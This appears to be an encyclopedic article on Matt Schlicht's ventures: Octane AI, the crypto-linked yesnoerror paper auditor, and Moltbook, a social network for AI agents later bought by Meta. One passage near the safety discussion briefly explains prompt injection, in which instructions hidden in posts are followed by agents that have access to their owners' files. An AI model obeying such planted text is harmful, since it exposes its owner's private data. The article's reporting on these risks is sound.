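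Parr's favorite example has the same weakness. He writes that the skincare brand Bambu Earth makes more than $10 million a year by sending everyone who clicks on its ads to its quiz. If all those visitors have to go through the quiz, it gets credit for every sale the ads produce, including sales to people who would have bought from an ordinary product page.

In July 2021 Octane AI (2021) announced another $5 million in funding, led by Javelin Venture Partners, bringing its total to $14 million. It had also started selling pop-ups that asked visitors questions, and Shopify's staff had voted it the best app of its type. Schlicht now talked less about bots than about "zero-party data", marketing jargon for information that customers choose to give a company. He said that brands should let customers decide what to share instead of relying on outside companies to track them. This was a real change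 from a pre-ticked checkbox. It also suited the company, since stricter privacy rules were making tracking harder and its quizzes offered shops a replacement.

### Language models and new management

Octane AI began using large language models before most people had heard of them. Parr told the podcast that the company joined OpenAI's first private test in 2020 and built a writing assistant, Octi, on the early tools. By 2023 it also sold software that recommended products automatically and analyzed customers' reviews. More recently, Octane AI's *This isn’t just a quiz. It’s your store finally listening back* has advertised CORE-1, a "commerce reasoning model" that is supposed to work out each shopper's questions as it goes, so merchants no longer have to plan every path. The company lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its technologies, so CORE-1 may well run on one of their models.

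Parr said in 2023, and again in November 2024, that the company was profitable. He published no accounts with either statement, and Schlicht had earlier declined to tell Warner the company's revenue, so the claim rests on the founders' word. Profitability is plausible for a small company with thousands of paying shops.

*Matt Schlicht built Moltbook in a weekend* (TBPN Digest, 2026), a summary of his appearance on the technology talk show TBPN on 2 February 2026, instead describes Octane as a Messenger bot company that "failed partly because LLMs didn't exist yet". The summary does not present this as a quotation from Schlicht, so it is weak evidence of what he said. It is wrong about Octane AI, which was still in business. It fits the celebrity bots better, since a language model could have given fans an actual conversation. The cart reminders did not need a language model, and they nearly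 failed because of Facebook's freeze.

Schlicht and Parr left in March 2026 to join Meta, which was buying Moltbook, the site that had grown out of Schlicht's work with AI agents. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advised Octane AI on the sale, so the company probably owned Moltbook. Octane AI continues with Gabriel Menezes as chief executive and Marina Pérez Garcia as president. It also calls both of them co-founders, though neither was among the three people who started the company in 2016. Its team page shows 19 people and no longer includes K-Brooks.

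In October Octane AI (2026) released Phoenix, which builds a quiz from a written request or a document. According to the announcement, it then follows thousands of paths that a shopper could take, looking for dead ends and for products that the quiz can never recommend. Shoppers can upload a photo, so the result can depend on a pet's size or the condition of someone's hair. The company claims that 190 million quiz starts have led to 15 million orders worth $1.4 billion, which is about $93 an order and one order for every 13 quiz starts. The total has grown quickly from the $73 million that it reported in July 2021, but as with the Doe Lashes figure, nobody knows how many of those orders the shops would have received without a quiz.

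## AI agents, the launch of Moltbook and the move to Meta

According to Axios, Schlicht began working on AI agents in 2023, while he was still running Octane AI. In TBPN's *Full Interview* (2026), recorded a few days after Moltbook's launch, he blamed the failure of Octane's Messenger bots on the lack of language models. After OpenAI released its GPT language models, he took up what is now called vibe coding, describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write it. He said he did this every day. Two of his AI projects attracted large audiences, first an agent that looked for mistakes in scientific papers and then Moltbook.

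### yesnoerror

The first project was Schlicht's agent yesnoerror, which would use OpenAI's o1 model to search for mistakes in tens of millions of published papers. The project began with an October 2024 paper that warned of toxic flame retardants in black plastic utensils. A multiplication mistake in the paper put the safe daily dose at a tenth of the correct figure. According to the project's description on DEX Screener, a site that tracks cryptocurrency trading, o1 found the mistake when someone gave it the paper.

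It also had a cryptocurrency token, YNE, on the Solana blockchain. CoinDesk describes the token as a way for holders to request priority reviews of papers, but the papers that most need checking are not necessarily the ones that cryptocurrency traders care about.

Publicity for yesnoerror mixed up its research and the trading in its token. According to the notes to ChainStories' *How I built a multi million dollar startup in 24 hours* (2025), a podcast interview with Schlicht, yesnoerror "raised over $150M in volume" on its first day. Trading volume counts every sale, so a token that changes hands ten times counts ten times, and most of the money goes to other traders rather than to the project. The agent had also audited more than 10,000 papers and found more than 100 errors, according to the notes. Language models raise false alarms, so the error count means little unless a person confirmed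 the errors, and the notes mention no such check.

The price of yesnoerror's token had been falling until Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, praised the project. It then rose by more than 80 percent, according to Coinspeaker's *yesnoerror’s YNE Token Surges Over 80% Following Reid Hoffman’s Endorsement*. Unlike ZapChain, yesnoerror found many people who wanted its currency, but they could make or lose money on it without reading any papers.

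The project later shifted to posting summaries of new papers, which is easier than auditing the scientific literature. Its profile on X, which Earlybird reproduces, now describes it as the "best way to learn about cutting edge AI research". It is unclear whether the auditing continues.

### How Schlicht and his agent built Moltbook

In January 2026 many programmers were trying OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, by Peter Steinberger, a developer in Vienna. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, called it the hottest project in AI. It was two months old, and more than 114,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, where programmers share code. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, where it can open and change files, and it connects to messaging apps such as Signal. Owners extend it with "skills", downloadable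 files for tasks such as filtering spam or scheduling meetings.

Schlicht told TBPN that he bought a Mac Mini to run his agent. He knew he didn't need a separate machine, but he liked seeing it when he walked past. He kept reading posts by people who admired OpenClaw but didn't know what to do with it, and he thought they lacked imagination. He wanted his own agent to have a purpose beyond "managing to-dos or answering emails", he told the New York Times in an interview that Lichtenberg quotes. So he decided it would found the first social network for AI agents, and named it Clawd Clawderberg, after Mark Zuckerberg.

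Schlicht asked for a site like Reddit where only agents could post directly, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. He reasoned that agents don't need buttons and pictures, so his plan was for them to read and post through an API, following instructions in a skill file, while people viewed an ordinary website.

AI wrote Moltbook's code. "I didn’t write a single line of code for @moltbook," Schlicht posted on X, as quoted in *Hacking Moltbook* by the cloud security company Wiz. He said he only had a vision for the technical architecture. Lichtenberg credits Clawd Clawderberg with building the site on Schlicht's instructions. Schlicht may also have used other AI programming tools, since he told TBPN that he worked with Cursor, Codex and Claude Code, but he did not say which of them he used for Moltbook. Ten years earlier, he had needed an engineer, K-Brooks, to write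 the first version of Octane AI.

Moltbook opened on Wednesday, 28 January 2026. Platformer reported that Schlicht started work on it that same day, but he told TBPN that he made it over a weekend. He probably built it on the weekend before the launch, 24 and 25 January.

Gizmodo pointed out that an agent can join Moltbook only if its owner signs it up. The owner tells the agent to join, the agent registers an account, and the owner links that account to their own X account. Moltbook then instructs the agent to check its feed regularly. On each visit, the agent reads what others have written and can post, comment or vote. Schlicht says the site never suggests what agents should write about.

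By Schlicht's account, nobody came for about three hours. He messaged Matt Van Horn, a friend he knew had an agent, and begged him to sign it up. After that, Moltbook spread through its link to X, because people saw others connecting their agents and wanted to try it. WBUR (2026) put the count at more than 37,000 agents in the first few days and 1.5 million within a week.

Most of those agents had never posted or commented. Platformer reported about 124,000 posts when the site claimed 1.5 million members, so at least nine in ten had never written a post. The site's counter also showed a little over 500,000 comments in early February. Even if every post and comment had come from a different agent, more than half would have written nothing.

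The agents that did post were strange enough to attract a human audience. Some invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others proposed a language that people could not read. One agent wrote, "Humans brag about waking up at 5 AM ..." in a post quoted in NPR's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* (2026).

One of TBPN's hosts noticed that the agents wrote mostly about being agents, and rarely about topics like cars or politics. Schlicht replied that each agent draws on what it has learned from its owner, so an agent whose owner talks about physics will probably post about physics. This doesn't explain why so many agents wrote about the same subject. Platformer, citing the blogger Scott Alexander, offers a better explanation. Many of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude, and copies of Claude tend to drift into discussing consciousness when they talk to one another. Ethan Mollick,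 who studies AI at the Wharton School, told NPR that models learn "how to act like a crazy AI on Reddit" from Reddit itself and from science fiction.

### A "parallel life" for bots

Schlicht described his hopes for Moltbook most fully on TBPN. He imagined that every person would have a bot in the digital world that worked for its owner and spent the rest of its time with other bots, much as people have jobs and then go on TikTok to complain and see their friends. He called this a "parallel life". He said famous people's bots would be popular from the start, but a bot could also make an unknown person famous. In a year or two, he said, this would become an "alternate reality" that runs all day and needs no headset.

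Schlicht thought of Moltbook largely as entertainment. He had once wanted to play a game like World of Warcraft by talking to an AI character that only partly listened, so he could wake up to find it had done something surprising. Moltbook was the "most dumbed down version" of that idea. He compared it to the television show Survivor, with the bots on an island and AI "producers" deciding where to point the cameras. He also said he could not remember when AI had last made him laugh.

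A new social network usually starts empty, and people who find it empty leave. Schlicht cited Brian Kim, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, who had written that Moltbook avoids this because agents keep posting when people would get bored. But people still have to want to read what the agents write, which is why the producers matter to the plan. Fans had little reason to revisit Octane AI's celebrity bots, even though those were always available too.

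Schlicht's business plan was to give every agent a central identity. Agents would sign in to other services with their Moltbook accounts, much as people sign in to many websites with Facebook. Developers could then build games, job boards or payment services for agents and find customers on Moltbook. He asked Y Combinator to invite start-ups to do so. Wiz counted almost 30,000 email addresses on the early-access list for the developer tools. After Facebook's rule changes had wrecked Tracks.by and nearly closed Octane AI, Schlicht was proposing to own the platform that other people's companies would depend on. He told TBPN that making money from it was not his main focus yet.

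He has said much less about safety. He warned TBPN's audience to "be careful" about connecting an agent, because both OpenClaw and Moltbook were experimental, and he promised that the problems would be fixed. One host asked about privacy, giving the example of an agent that does its owner's taxes and then mentions the owner's income in a post. Schlicht called the subject "super, super, super important". He said agents were smart enough that they mostly would not reveal such details on their own, and that Moltbook would add moderation to check posts before they appeared.

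A filter of that kind could catch a credit card number, but it would be less likely to catch a post that reveals something private in ordinary words, because it has no information about what the owner considers private. Schlicht's favorite thing about Moltbook is that each agent brings to its conversations what it has learned from working for a particular person, which is also why it has secrets to leak.

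Agents can also be tricked. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or message, and an agent that reads it follows them as if they came from its owner. An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook reads posts by strangers all day with access to its owner's files. Platformer advised readers not to connect one unless they had a spare laptop with no personal data on it. Willison thought OpenClaw was the current project most likely to end in a disaster like the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

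Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, told NPR that people should think of agents as animals, which can make decisions their owners do not expect, and that giving them a place to interact without supervision was a bad idea. Schlicht did not respond to NPR's requests for an interview. When TBPN asked whether AI safety people had contacted him, he joked that he was in a bunker "locking everybody out", then described how busy his phone was. When asked whether anyone had pressed him to shut the site down, he said that nobody had come to his house yet.

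Schlicht has not said whether he thinks agents are conscious. He wrote on X that Moltbook gave bots a place to spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind", and that they were creating a civilization. He was probably describing how the site feels to watch, rather than claiming that agents get tired or enjoy company. He also described them to TBPN as a kind of Tamagotchi, the electronic pet that children in the 1990s had to feed. In his Octane AI years he had been impatient with customers who wanted a bot that knew it was alive, and he has not said whether he has since changed his mind.

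### Fake posts and unanswered comments

The most damaging criticism was that people had written some of the agents' best-known posts. Wiz found that Moltbook had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a simple program. The post that frightened the most people seemed to show agents planning a secret language. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* (2026), a human had exploited a security flaw to post it under an agent's name. Platformer reported that several popular screenshots were fake, including those that had led Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, to call Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

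Wiz also found that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. One person could register any number of agents, so the membership figure is a poor measure of the site's popularity. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". That does not mean the posts were fake, because an agent in a fleet may still write its own. Alexander connected his own agent and found that it wrote much like the others, which suggests that much of the material was real.

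Schlicht said on TBPN that investors had asked him how he would stop owners from influencing their agents, a question he thought was "really stupid". Anyone could run a million bots in a sealed simulation, he said, and it would be the "most boring thing ever". He wanted agents to reflect their owners, obey them most of the time and occasionally surprise them. When agents began reporting the site's bugs to one another, he did not care whether a person had told them to.

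This is a reasonable defense of owners who steer their agents, but it does not cover people who pretend to be agents. If Moltbook is worth watching because a bot might do something its owner did not expect, viewers need some assurance that a bot did it. On X, Schlicht was also describing the agents as the makers of a civilization, which encouraged people to believe the agents were acting alone.

Wiz reported that a misconfigured database had exposed private data and let outsiders alter posts, and that Moltbook's team closed the gaps within hours with Wiz's help. The Next Web reported that Schlicht acknowledged the flaw and reset every agent's access key.

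David Holtz, a professor at Columbia, questioned whether the agents were holding conversations. He estimated that 93.5 percent of their comments got no reply, according to Lichtenberg. Many comments on human sites also go unanswered, so the figure would be more informative alongside a comparable one for Reddit. Still, it fits poorly with Schlicht's description of bots that vent to each other and make friends. Schlicht does not seem to have responded to the estimate.

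Lichtenberg raised the possibility that Moltbook was "guerrilla marketing" for Octane AI, which also sells AI agents. Octane AI did not immediately respond to his request for comment. The theory is weak, because Octane AI's customers are merchants who want to increase their sales, and a site full of bots discussing their existence is an odd way to reach them. In his first big interview after the launch, Schlicht promoted Moltbook and mentioned Octane only as the maker of stupid Messenger bots.

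Cryptocurrency gives more reason for suspicion because of Schlicht's history with yesnoerror. The encyclopedia entry *Moltbook* reports that a token called MOLT launched alongside the site and rose by more than 1,800 percent within a day. The entry does not connect Schlicht to the token, and people often name tokens after whatever is popular at the time.

### The sale to Meta

Meta announced on 10 March 2026, six weeks after Moltbook's launch, that it was buying the site. It did not disclose the price. Schlicht and Parr were to start on 16 March at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI unit led by Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI.

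In a statement quoted by The Next Web, a Meta spokesperson praised the team's "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory" and said the purchase would open up new ways for agents to work for people and businesses. These stated reasons had little to do with the posts that made Moltbook famous. Such a directory would let one person's agent find another's and identify whom it acts for. For example, someone's agent could look up a restaurant's agent to book a table. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* (2026) likewise describes a network on which agents could verify their identities and carry out tasks for their owners.

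This is close to the central identity that Schlicht had described to TBPN, and it was the least finished part of Moltbook. The link to X could connect an agent to an owner, but Wiz had shown that it could not prove the agent was an AI. Meta was therefore probably paying more for the idea and the two men than for a working directory. It may also have wanted to keep up with OpenAI, which had hired Steinberger in February to work on personal agents, as noted in Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026).

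Parr's role in Moltbook is unclear. In early February Lichtenberg, NPR and Platformer all named Schlicht alone as its creator, and Schlicht did not mention Parr to TBPN, though he sometimes said "we" when describing the work. Reports began calling Parr a co-founder at the time of the sale. DW (2026) attributes the title to Meta's announcement, and the Associated Press used it too. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) more cautiously called Schlicht the creator and Parr his "business partner". Parr may have joined once the site became popular and needed more than one person to run it. He may also have had a claim through Octane AI, if that company owned Moltbook.

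The Next Web reported that Meta had begun reorganizing Wang's unit earlier that month, before the two arrived, and that Wang had clashed with other senior executives. Meta did not name a product that would use Moltbook or say what Schlicht would work on. About four months after the launch, the encyclopedia entry still listed the site as active and owned by Meta.
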